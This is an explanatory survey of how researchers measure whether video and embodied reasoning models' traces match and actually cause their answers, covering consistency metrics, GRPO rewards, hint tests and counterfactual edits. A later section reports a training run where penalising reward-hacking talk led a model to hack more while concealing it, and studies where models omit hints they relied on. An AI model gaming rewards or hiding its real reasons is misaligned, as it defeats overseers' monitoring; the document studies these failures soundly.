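A model's reasoning trace can reach a different conclusion from its final answer. For one clip from a shooting game, the question is what the player sees on leaving a building, and the correct option is C, smoke. The model Video-R1 goes through the options in its trace, plays down smoke and settles on D, the player's teammates. It then answers C and gets full credit.

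The example comes from *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often a model's trace and answer disagree. Trace-answer consistency means that the model's answer matches the conclusion of its trace. Without it, an engineer who reads a robot's trace to predict its next action may predict the wrong one.

### Two ways to measure consistency

One method is to extract the trace's own conclusion and compare it with the final answer. Maaz and colleagues do this for correct answers only:

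consistency = correct answers whose trace reaches the same option / all correct answers

A language model reads the trace without the final answer and returns the last option explicitly chosen in it. It is instructed not to infer anything, so the check covers only stated conclusions. Suppose a trace describes the sponge landing on the counter, then ends "so the sponge is in the drawer, and the answer is yes". If the final answer is also "yes", the response counts as consistent, even though the trace contradicts itself.

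A stricter method would catch this. The tester removes the trace's stated conclusion and the model's answer, then asks a judge which option the rest of the trace supports. Here the judge should say "no". A judge that knows the answer may read support for it into a vague trace, so the answer is hidden. But this method relies on the judge's own logic, the area where model judges agreed least with people.

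Both methods need a category for traces that support no option. The extraction instructions in *Video-R2* require a letter for every multiple-choice question, but a trace can reject all the options, as one in *Cosmos-Reason1* does.

High consistency is also weaker evidence that the answer depends on the trace when questions are easy. If a model produced its trace and its answer independently, and the traces reached the right option 80% of the time, 80% of its correct answers would still have a matching trace. Testers should therefore report how often the traces' conclusions are right.

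Inconsistency between the trace and the answer can also distort measured accuracy. On PAI-Bench-U, the small model that extracts the chosen letter takes the whole response as input, so when the trace gives D and the answer gives C, it might return either. Running it separately on the trace and the answer would remove the ambiguity and measure their consistency.

### How consistent current models are

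Maaz and colleagues compared Video-R2, a model they trained, with four other models on 11 video benchmarks, including VideoMME and MINERVA. All five models have about 7 billion parameters and were tested with the same frame limit.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Video attention score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 51.0 | 73.6 | 45.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 48.9 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 51.1 | 78.2 | 48.9 |
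| VideoRFT | 51.3 | 79.5 | 60.8 |
| Video-R2 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

So between 18% and 26% of the correct answers followed a trace that had chosen something else.

The video attention score comes from a judge model, not from the internal attention of the model being tested. The judge reads the trace without the video and rates it from 0 to 10 for concrete visual detail, such as colours, positions and the order of events. It is told to score these details whether or not they are true. The score therefore measures claimed reliance on the video, and a trace that invents a sponge could score as well as one that describes the real sponge. The score also depends on the judge. When a second model repeated the scoring, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.71, and only 0.65 for Video-R2's traces.

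Maaz and colleagues leave wrong answers out of the main consistency figure because including them could make a model look better than it is. They also publish the figure for all answers, which is higher for every model. We can combine the two to compare answers that follow the trace with those that contradict it.

On MINERVA, Video-R2 is right more often when its answer contradicts its reasoning trace than when it follows it. Out of every 1,000 questions, 151 answers contradict the trace, and 87 of those (58%) are correct. Of the other 849 answers, 262 (31%) are correct, which makes overall accuracy 34.9%. The other four models show the same pattern, with 52% to 63% of contradictory answers correct and 28% to 31% of the rest.

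This pattern probably arises because the final answer draws on something the trace's conclusion leaves out, perhaps a detail the model detected but did not write about. Mistakes by the extraction model would not produce the pattern, since answers wrongly flagged as contradictory should be right about as often as any others. For these models, then, a contradiction often indicates that the trace is wrong and the answer is right.

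### What an outcome reward teaches

One explanation is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Cosmos-Reason1* uses two rewards, neither of which depends on what the trace says. The first is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, in this case whether the chosen option matches the answer key. The second checks whether the reasoning and the answer are between the right markers.

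For each question, the model writes nine responses, and the algorithm, called GRPO, compares each one with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all nine responses have the right format and three have the right answer. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. In one correct response, the model may have tracked the sponge into the drawer. In another, it may have described a sponge that was never there, and in the third, the trace may end in "no" before the model answers "yes". All three get the same advantage, so training makes all three more likely, including their traces.

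An outcome reward can still improve traces indirectly. If sound reasoning leads to the right option more often than faulty reasoning does, it gets rewarded more often. That probably explains why the small Llama model trained on maths answers also wrote sounder traces for that kind of problem. The effect should be weaker on yes/no questions, where a faulty trace followed by a guess receives full reward about half the time.

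This training raised Cosmos-Reason1-7B's average score from 60.7% to 65.7%. The average covers seven question sets, with all the common-sense questions counted as one set.

| Questions | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.3 | 56.2 | +1.9 |
| BridgeData V2 | 58.8 | 73.5 | +14.7 |
| RoboVQA | 83.8 | 86.8 | +3.0 |
| AgiBot | 49.4 | 54.2 | +4.8 |
| HoloAssist | 63.0 | 60.0 | −3.0 |
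| Driving | 55.6 | 67.0 | +11.4 |
| RoboFail | 60.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |

BridgeData V2 and driving account for three quarters of the gain. Weighting all 1,214 questions equally reduces it from 5.0 points to 3.7.

NVIDIA trained on 240 BridgeData V2 questions and 200 driving questions, but sampled each of its training sets equally often. If those sets are the nine it lists, each BridgeData V2 or driving question came up about 30 times or more, compared with once or twice for a common-sense question. Repetition may have taught the model how these collections label actions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model got worse on HoloAssist even though those questions came up just as often.

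The gain from 60.7% to 65.7% also doesn't show whether the traces improved. They may have become more accurate, or the model may have learned to choose better options while writing much the same text as before. Contradictory responses like Video-R1's count towards both scores. NVIDIA could settle this by measuring how consistent the traces are with the answers before and after training.

### Consistency before and after training

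Maaz and colleagues made this comparison on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first fine-tuned it to imitate about 10,000 written traces, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. The last column is accuracy multiplied by consistency, which estimates the share of questions with both a correct answer and a trace that reaches it. The estimate is approximate because both figures are averages over benchmarks.

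| Training | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Correct and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 26 |
| Imitation of written traces | 48.9 | 96.8 | 47 |
| Imitation, then outcome and format rewards | 52.3 | 76.8 | 40 |
| The same, plus a reward for timestamps | 52.7 | 77.5 | 41 |
| The same, with the timestamp reward only for consistent traces (Video-R2) | 53.0 | 81.6 | 43 |
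| Timestamp reward for all traces, plus a separate consistency reward | 49.3 | 98.4 | 49 |

Outcome-based training raised accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered consistency by 20. The model after this training is therefore preferable only for someone who doesn't need its trace to lead to the answer.

The 96.8% consistency after imitation is less impressive given how the training traces were made. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them after being given the correct answers, and the researchers discarded any trace that reached a different conclusion. The model therefore learned from explanations that always end in the correct answer, and this pattern is easier to copy than the ability to find the answer.

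NVIDIA's fine-tuning traces have a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, wrote many of them from captions, and a cleaning step removed phrases such as "the description". For the clips played forwards or backwards, NVIDIA told the model writing the traces which direction each clip played. A model trained on such text may learn to write as if it had watched closely even when it has not.

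Maaz and colleagues also report that the outcome reward lowered the video attention score from 69.7% to 61.5%. The second figure is probably a misprint, because the same results list 75.8% on five general benchmarks and 61.5% on six reasoning benchmarks, which average 68.0% across all eleven. If so, the score fell by less than two points, and adding the timestamp reward raised it by about two points, not eight.

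Further evidence comes from next-action questions, the kind on which models do worst in PAI-Bench-U. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on first-person videos of people in kitchens and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each trace sufficiently supported its answer. After outcome-based training, 57.9% of traces did. In one example, the trace suggests moving a golf ball to the tee, but the model answers "hit ball with club".

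They conclude that this training often damages consistency, but give no consistency figure for the model before training. In *Video-R2*, the untrained model scored only 55.5% for consistency when prompted to reason. Judging by the two percentages, which come from different tests, consistency may have been low before outcome-based training and stayed roughly the same. The clearest fall, from 96.8% to 76.8%, happened in a model that had already learned to be consistent.

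Chen and colleagues also found that part of the problem comes from a penalty that GRPO normally includes to keep the model's wording close to that of an earlier version. When they removed the penalty and kept the outcome reward, consistency rose from 57.9% to 70.0%, and accuracy also rose. Their explanation is that the penalty restrains the trace more than the answer because the trace is much longer, so the answer can improve while the trace changes little.

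In the golf example, the trained model's internal attention to the ball on the tee was higher, even though its trace did not always mention such objects. This is consistent with better perception improving the answer, but a single example can't establish it.

### Rewards for consistency

Chen and colleagues add a bonus for traces that make the correct answer more predictable. A second model, a slowly updated copy of the one in training, reads the video, the question and the trace, and assigns a probability to the correct answer. A correct response gets a 0.5 bonus if this probability is at least about average among the correct responses to the same question.

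Suppose three responses are correct and the copy gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The average is 0.75, so only the first two get the bonus. If the copy could answer from the video alone, all three probabilities would be higher, so comparing them would still favour the more helpful traces.

The table compares this method, GRPO-CARE, with three alternatives. "Familiar" questions come from the same collection of kitchen videos as the training data, and "new" questions involve other places and tasks.

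| Training | Accuracy, familiar (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 52.3 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| Outcome reward, no wording penalty | 55.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Extra reward if the copy answers correctly after reading the trace | 55.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Dropping the penalty accounts for about half of GRPO-CARE's improvement in consistency over the standard method. Adding the bonus on top of that raises consistency by 12.4 points and accuracy by 2.1 points on new questions. With 1,321 new questions, the accuracy gain exceeds its margin of error only if one of the two models was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 15% of them.

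In *Video-R2*, rewarding consistency directly raised it to 98.4% but reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 49.3%. On VideoMathQA, a benchmark of maths questions about videos, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 20.0%. Maaz and colleagues attribute the loss to too much emphasis on self-agreement. The MINERVA figures suggest how this could happen. If answers that contradict the trace are right more often than those that follow it, a model that learns to follow its trace will lose some correct answers.

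GRPO-CARE avoids part of this problem by giving its bonus only to correct responses. *Video-R2* also gives its consistency reward to wrong answers, so a model can earn it when its answer repeats a mistake from its trace.

Neither method ensures that the reasoning is sound, because a model can become more consistent by finding better evidence or by adding "therefore, C" to the end of an irrelevant trace.

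### Rewards for grounded steps

The timestamp reward in *Video-R2* tries to address this by checking what the trace says along the way. A language model extracts every claim with a timestamp from the trace and from a reference trace. Two claims match if their times are no more than two seconds apart and their wording is similar enough, and each reference claim can match only once. The reward is:

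timestamp reward = matched claims / all timestamped claims in the trace

In the final version, the reward is zero if the trace and the answer disagree. A trace with four timestamped claims, three of which match, gets 0.75, plus one point for the right answer and one for the format.

The reward measures precision, so a trace with a single safe claim can get full reward. Maaz and colleagues also tried an F1 version that penalises omissions. With it, consistency rose from 81.6% to 85.8%, but accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.8%. They suspect that the F1 version encouraged the model to add unnecessary timestamps. The references also do not list every relevant event.

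Accuracy improves only modestly. The timestamp reward and its consistency condition together added 0.7 points to the accuracy reached with the outcome reward, and Video-R2's 53.0% is only 1.1 points above what the original Qwen model scores when it answers without writing a trace. The main gain over the outcome reward is that the traces match the answers about five points more often.

Even that gain needs an independent check. Maaz and colleagues used the same language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to judge the consistency of traces during training and to measure it afterwards. The model's instructions differed between the two uses, but training may have taught Video-R2 to write traces that this particular model rates as consistent. Chen and colleagues used the slowly updated copy to provide the bonus and a separate model, GPT-4.1, to measure consistency.

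### When training changes what the trace admits

A trace score can improve while the behaviour behind it gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

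If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the language about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The penalized run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it. It penalized the model for admitting something bad, whereas the timestamp and consistency rewards encourage a model to write something good, so it does not show that those rewards make models hide anything.

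A similar penalty could still do harm in video benchmarks. In the MINERVA question about the electrical connector, the trace shows that the model guessed some of the digits. If training penalised such admissions, the model might learn to read the digits properly, but it would be easier to leave the admission out, and the trace would then get a better grade for the same guess.

Rewards can also raise a trace score without improving what it is supposed to indicate. The direct consistency reward in *Video-R2* raised the video attention score from 69.4% to 74.5%, as the traces contained more claims of visual evidence, but accuracy fell by almost four points.

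A trace score therefore loses value as a measurement once developers train on it. It can still be useful for training, as GRPO-CARE's results suggest, but developers then need other evidence that the traces have improved. They could keep some checks out of training, such as human grading of logic or comparison with a simulator's event logs, and use a different judge for the final measurement. Benchmark designers could keep some reference traces private, as Meta FAIR does with the answers to part of IntPhys 2, and ask developers to state which trace scores they used in training.

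## Testing whether the trace produced the answer

Suppose a clip shows an ice cube in a hot pan, and the model must choose whether the ice melts, turns green, grows or stays the same. The model can choose "melts" from the options alone, then write that heat flows from the metal into the ice, whose edges soften until only a puddle remains. A judge would rate this trace highly because the physics is right, the description fits the clip and the conclusion matches the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without the clip.

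This trace is true and coherent but not faithful. A trace is faithful if it describes the considerations that actually produced the answer. A poor trace can be faithful, as when the model answering the MINERVA connector question wrote that it had guessed the digits.

A reader can't see what led a model to its answer, so researchers test whether the trace is faithful by changing the question, the trace or the video and checking how this affects the answer.

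### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer moves to B, the clue probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it:

disclosure rate = traces that mention the clue / answers that the clue changed

Miles Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test for modern language models in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that suggesting an answer shifted the models' choices, but their traces did not mention the suggestion.

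Anthropic applied the test to newer models, trained to write long traces, in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the clue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. For clues that presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access or something similar, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that omitted the clue were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude with rewards for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems raised its disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

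Some answers change between runs even without a clue. Suppose 30 answers change to the hinted option when a clue is added, and 10 of their traces mention the clue, a disclosure rate of 33%. If five answers also change to that option in a repeat run without the clue, the clue caused only about 25 of the changes, and the disclosure rate is closer to 40%.

Disclosure varies with the type of clue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates of 35.5% and 53.9% for two types that rely on social pressure, and 77.7% and 79.4% for two that involve breaking rules.

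*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that doesn't mention the clue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If so, sampling more traces for the same question should eventually produce one that does. When the clue was a professor's opinion, sampling 16 traces succeeded almost 90% of the time for one small Gemma model, but less than 50% of the time for two other models. Extra traces hardly helped when the clue was in the metadata or was shown as black squares. The distinction is fair, but an engineer investigating a robot's mistake usually has only one trace, which can be as misleading if it is incomplete as if it is false.

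A trace that omits the clue therefore leaves out a real cause of the answer, even if everything in it is true. If the trace does mention the clue, it passes the test for that clue only, and the same model's traces might still leave out an influence that nobody planted, such as the rule that an open gripper means a finished task.

### Cues in the picture

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the hint test to images. It used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, is closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint printed on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions.

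Models trained with reinforcement learning disclosed cues far more often than the others, which almost never did. But even these models disclosed visual cues less often than textual ones, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position. The researchers suspect that a model mentions a cue only if relying on it seems reasonable. Models acknowledged using the background to tell water birds from land birds, but none acknowledged relying on gender to judge hair colour, although many of their traces mentioned gender.

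Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested visual and textual cues together. One question asks for the colour of an eight-sided shape. The shape is purple, but marks on the image, a text hint or both point to red. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 such scenes, all of which it had answered correctly without cues.

| Result | Image marks only | Image marks and text hint |
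|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Of these, mentioned the image marks | 4 | 8 |
| Of these, mentioned the text hint | – | 40 |
| Of these, mentioned no cue | 40 | 6 |

Adding the text hint made the model err more often, yet counting any mention of a cue would show a large improvement in disclosure. The model still did not mention the image marks in 41 of the 49 errors. Asking it to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not help it resist them. On 40 of the scenes, errors with no mention of a cue fell from six to none, but the total number of errors stayed at 39.

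The gap between visual and textual cues depends on the model and the images. InternVL3.5 mentioned the marks on the shapes in 27 of its 31 errors. But on photographs with recoloured objects, the four models tested mentioned the image cue in only one of 39 errors. A model may also fail to report a mark that changed its answer because it never identified it as a mark.

These results suggest that visual shortcuts are the least likely to appear in the trace on a video benchmark. For example, if a model uses the speed of a robot's arm to judge success, its trace may not include any reference to speed.

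### Cutting the trace short or inserting an error

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) altered the trace and kept the question the same. In one test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer after the first sentence matches the answer after the full trace, the remaining sentences did not change it.

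In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2%, the correct option. When the altered sentence gives 20% instead of 24%, the model calculates 6% and chooses 4.67%.

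The researchers ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice text questions, five of which are in the table. Dependence is averaged over the points where they altered the trace. A value of 0 means that altering the trace never changed the answer, and 1 means that it always did.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, error inserted |
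|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easiest questions, the trace had little effect on the answer. Reasoning dependence, the gain in accuracy from reasoning, can't replace these tests. On LogiQA, for example, the trace added only one point of accuracy but often changed the answer, presumably correcting some answers and making others wrong.

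Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots. Accuracy was no higher than without a trace, so the extra computation from longer text does not explain why traces helped this model.

An unchanged answer after an inserted error is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the trace, corrected the error or, in a video question, looked at the frames again. To separate these cases, a tester could ask for the answer from the altered trace without the video. A changed answer shows that the model used the altered trace, but models rarely receive edited traces in normal use, and the trace may still omit other influences on the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that a hidden factor could shape both the trace and the answer.

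Models that "think with images" zoom in on parts of a picture and add the crops to their traces. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the text and the crops separately. Inserting errors in the text lowered the model DeepEyes's accuracy on V* Bench, a test of small details in large images, by 13.1 points. Replacing the crops with the wrong parts of the image lowered it by only 1.1 points. For another model, Pixel-Reasoner, the losses were 8.2 and 1.6 points.

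They conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their traces. But they kept the text fixed when they swapped the crops, so any correct description of the original crop remained in the trace. The result shows that the answer relies on the text once it is written, though the crops may still have shaped that text.

Altered traces affect embodied models as well. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested navigation models with traces that described the scene correctly but reached the wrong conclusion, and their decisions got worse. The decline was slightly smaller than with a fixed trace unrelated to the scene, perhaps because the correct description still helped the models choose correctly. In *Process-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2026), swapping words such as "cause" and "prevent" in the reasoning chain lowered output quality by about 8% to 10%. That system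 passes its chain to a separate component that writes the output, so some dependence on the chain is built in.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines both approaches by planting hints inside the traces of three open models, in 30,000 responses. The hints influenced the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge them.

### Changing the decisive detail

A tester can also alter the evidence and rerun the model. In the sponge minimal pair, moving the sponge from the drawer to the counter changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no".

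| Answer | Trace | What this shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Reports the new location | Both depend on the altered detail | Whether the answer came from the trace, or both came separately from the frames |
| Changes | Stays the same | The trace omits something that affected the answer | What the model responded to |
| Stays the same | Reports the new location | The reported detail did not determine the answer | What did |
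| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model did not respond to the change | Whether it missed the change or ignored the video |

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this test to still images. An editing model removes one object from each picture, such as a backpack, and eight open models answer the same question about both versions. The test compares the probabilities they give to each option:

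shift = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in probability

If removing an object changes the probabilities of three options from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention the removed object more often when the shift is large. The score is therefore the correlation between mentions and shifts, over about 5,300 image pairs from two datasets.

Traces written before the answer had average correlations of 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets. Explanations written after the answer had higher correlations for every model on both datasets, averaging 0.30 and 0.26. This is surprising if the trace before the answer is the reasoning that leads to it. It is possibly because a model describing a scene step by step lists many objects whether or not they matter, while a model explaining an answer it has already given selects the relevant ones. Even the highest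 average, 0.30, is low, accounting for only 9% of the variation.

The same study shows that a simpler score can mislead, because it counts a failure only when the model's top choice changes and the explanation doesn't mention the removed object. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.960 on one dataset when it explained its answers afterwards. But in a sample of 500 of those pairs, removing the object changed only 9.4% of its answers, so it would have scored about 0.906 even if it had never mentioned the object. Passing the same pictures through the editor without removing anything changed 3.6% of answers, so editing alone can also affect the results.

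Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (*Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, 2026) trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to cite a time span and a box in the video for each reasoning step. They then blacked out the cited boxes, reran the models and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

| What they blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong (%) | The same, for the control (%) |
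|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes in rendered collisions (CLEVRER) | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Cited boxes in real video (NExT-QA) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Every appearance of the cited objects in real video | 10.2 | 5.5 |

On the real videos, the cited boxes affected the answers hardly more than random boxes did, although they matched an object detector's output far better. A grounding check would have passed many of these citations even though the answers barely depended on them.

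The third row partly explains this. The named objects were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, but a trace cited only about two frames, so the model could find the same objects in other frames. The percentages are also low because the model judged each option separately as "yes" or "no", four in five options were wrong, and hiding an object rarely makes a model accept a wrong option. Among correct options, hiding the objects in every frame made 18.0% of the answers wrong, compared with 7.6% for the control.

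These results show which pixels the answer depends on, but not that the trace was involved, because models trained to answer CLEVRER questions without a trace depended on the same evidence. The researchers also scored only the answers, although the models wrote a new trace each time. Minimal pairs such as those in MVP supply two versions of a real clip, so testers could compare traces as well as answers without editing any video.

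### The dispute over what the text means

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the term "reasoning trace" is misleading. They accept that models perform better when they write intermediate text, but see little evidence that the text has the same meaning for the model as for a human reader. For example, the word "aha" in the output of DeepSeek's R1 is not by itself evidence of a sudden insight, though a reader may infer one.

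Their main experimental support comes from mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, including Kambhampati and Kaya Stechly, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm, including the cells it explored and the estimated length of each route.

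Models trained with these traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. Swapping the training traces between mazes, so that each trace described the wrong maze, produced models that did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning increased the number of correct paths without making the traces more valid.

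This is strong evidence that text can help a model without describing a valid solution. The maze models had trained on irrelevant traces and could have learned to use them as working space. Lanham and colleagues' model had never trained on dots, which may explain why rows of dots gave it no benefit. It is uncertain how far the maze result extends to large models that write in ordinary language, because they learned from text in which words usually carry their normal meaning, and inserted errors often change their answers.

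*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the reasoning text is an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of the underlying computation, even though a person can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps. It is roughly like a shopping list, which affects what someone buys without explaining how they planned the meals.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes three conditions that would favour the view that the written trace is the real reasoning. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer. Text of the same length without that content should not help as much. The answer should not be fixed in the model's internal state before the trace reaches it. The algebra results partly meet the first two conditions, but Lanham and colleagues' tests did not examine the third.

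### When the model needs the steps

The best reply to the sceptics is that a model can't solve some problems without writing out steps, so the text must contain information the answer depends on. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this. Across their eight sets of questions, answers depended most on the trace where accuracy without it was lowest. They also found that larger models, which need less help, wrote less faithful traces on most tasks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes later work in which answers depended more on the trace when problems required more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason.

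Anthropic also suggests that its own disclosure rates may be low because its questions were not hard enough to require a trace. However, it found that disclosure was lower on harder questions. With a hint, the model may not need to work through the steps even when the question is hard. Hint tests are therefore a poor way to find out whether hard questions produce faithful traces.

Difficulty isn't sufficient either, since the maze models benefited greatly from traces that were often invalid. A stronger test is to alter a step and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a ball is under the left of three cups, and a trace correctly reports that the left and middle cups swap places. If the tester changes this to a swap of the left and right cups, the answer should move from "middle" to "right". If the edit merely confused the model, its answers wouldn't favor "right".

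On PAI-Bench-U, extra reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 61.8% to 69.8%. The model therefore answered between 8% and 38% of the questions correctly only with that reasoning, depending on how many correct answers the reasoning changed to wrong ones. It could have reached its other correct answers with little or no written reasoning and added an explanation afterwards, as with the melting ice.

A trace is better evidence of how the model found its answer on questions that the model repeatedly fails without reasoning and repeatedly answers correctly with it. Testers could select those questions first, then cut the traces short and insert errors. Questions about hidden cups or the order of several events are likely candidates. The model can probably tell whether a sponge is visible in an open drawer without reasoning, so even a perfect trace for that question is weak evidence.

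### Traces that outsiders cannot read

These tests are harder to run on commercial models, which often show only part of the text they generate. OpenAI hides o1's intermediate text and sometimes provides a cleaned-up summary, as Kambhampati and colleagues note. Balasubramanian and colleagues had to rely on a "detailed summary" from OpenAI when they tested o4-mini, and they prompted Gemini to include its reasoning in the final answer. In their text-only tests, both models disclosed cues somewhat less often than open reasoning models did, but OpenAI's summaries may have left out some disclosures.

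*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. The model mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone reading only the visible answers would have concluded that the model concealed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, although the thinking text disclosed it in most of them.

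Outside testers can still plant hints or alter videos, because they control the input. But if the summary doesn't mention the altered detail, they can't tell whether the trace also omitted it. They usually can't cut or edit a hidden trace. Developers can run both kinds of test, and could publish the results for a fixed set of video questions or give independent evaluators access to the full traces. Otherwise, most outside evidence on faithfulness will come from open models, whose traces may differ from those of commercial models.

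## Judging embodied reasoning by the action that follows

A video of ice shows whether it is melting, but a clip used to ask what a robot should do next usually ends before the robot acts. Question-writers therefore take the answer from what the robot or person in the recording did next, though another action might have been as good or better.

A tester can also have a robot carry out the action and see whether the task gets done, which isn't possible with a statement about ice.

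### More than one sensible next step

*Cosmos-Reason1* uses the instruction "water the plant" to illustrate the difficulty. Someone might next grab the watering can, move it or pour from it, and each of these actions consists of smaller movements such as "move left" or "tilt down".

NVIDIA keeps all the options at one level of detail so that a step and one of its parts are never both options, but two options at the same level can still both be sensible. The table shows the options in each of the six embodied collections and one possible reason a sensible answer might not match the key.

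| Collection | Options | Why a sensible answer might not match |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | Small movements, such as "move left" | Two movements both bring the gripper closer |
| AgiBot | Subtasks from the same recording | The robot could do the subtasks in another order |
| HoloAssist | Finer steps towards the same goal | The person's next step was a mistake |
| Driving set | Manoeuvres, or yes and no | The best choice is to carry on, which is not an option |
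| RoboVQA | Yes and no | People disagree about when a task is finished |
| RoboFail | Yes and no | An obstacle makes the action hard but not impossible |

The AgiBot method makes shortcuts harder to use but ambiguous questions more likely, because every option is something the robot did at some point in the task. A robot packing groceries can pick up the apple before or after the grapes. HoloAssist deliberately includes people's mistakes and corrections, so a model that names the right step may get no credit if the person in the clip did something else next.

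One driving question shows how letter matching can favour the worse response. The car is on a narrow street with double yellow lines and parked cars on both sides, and the options are to turn right, turn left, change to the right lane or change to the left lane. Before reinforcement learning, Cosmos-Reason1-7B writes that moving left would take the car into oncoming traffic and is not possible, then chooses to move left. After reinforcement learning, it rejects all four options and answers "none". Only the first response can match the key, although "none" is much safer.

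Such cases can't be very common, since Zhou and colleagues' annotators chose the keyed action on 94.0% of BridgeData V2 questions. If a share q of the questions had two equally good options, and people picked between them at random but made no other mistakes, they would score 1 − q/2, so a score of 94% implies that q is 12%. Ties could be more common if the annotators share the habits of the robot's operator, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain why the best model scored only 50.0%.

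Benchmark designers could ask several annotators to mark every acceptable option, add "none of these" to the list, and give credit for any acceptable choice. They could separately report how often the model picked the recorded action. Unlike a single answer key, the two scores would distinguish choosing a good action from predicting what an agent will do.

### Obstacles a model has to notice

RoboFail tests a harder kind of action affordance than RoboVQA, in which something physical blocks the action. A hypothetical example is a robot that has to put a bowl in a microwave whose door is shut. When an action is impossible in RoboVQA, it is usually because the instruction doesn't fit the scene. NVIDIA selected RoboFail's 100 examples by hand, favouring those that need close observation or attention to the whole clip.

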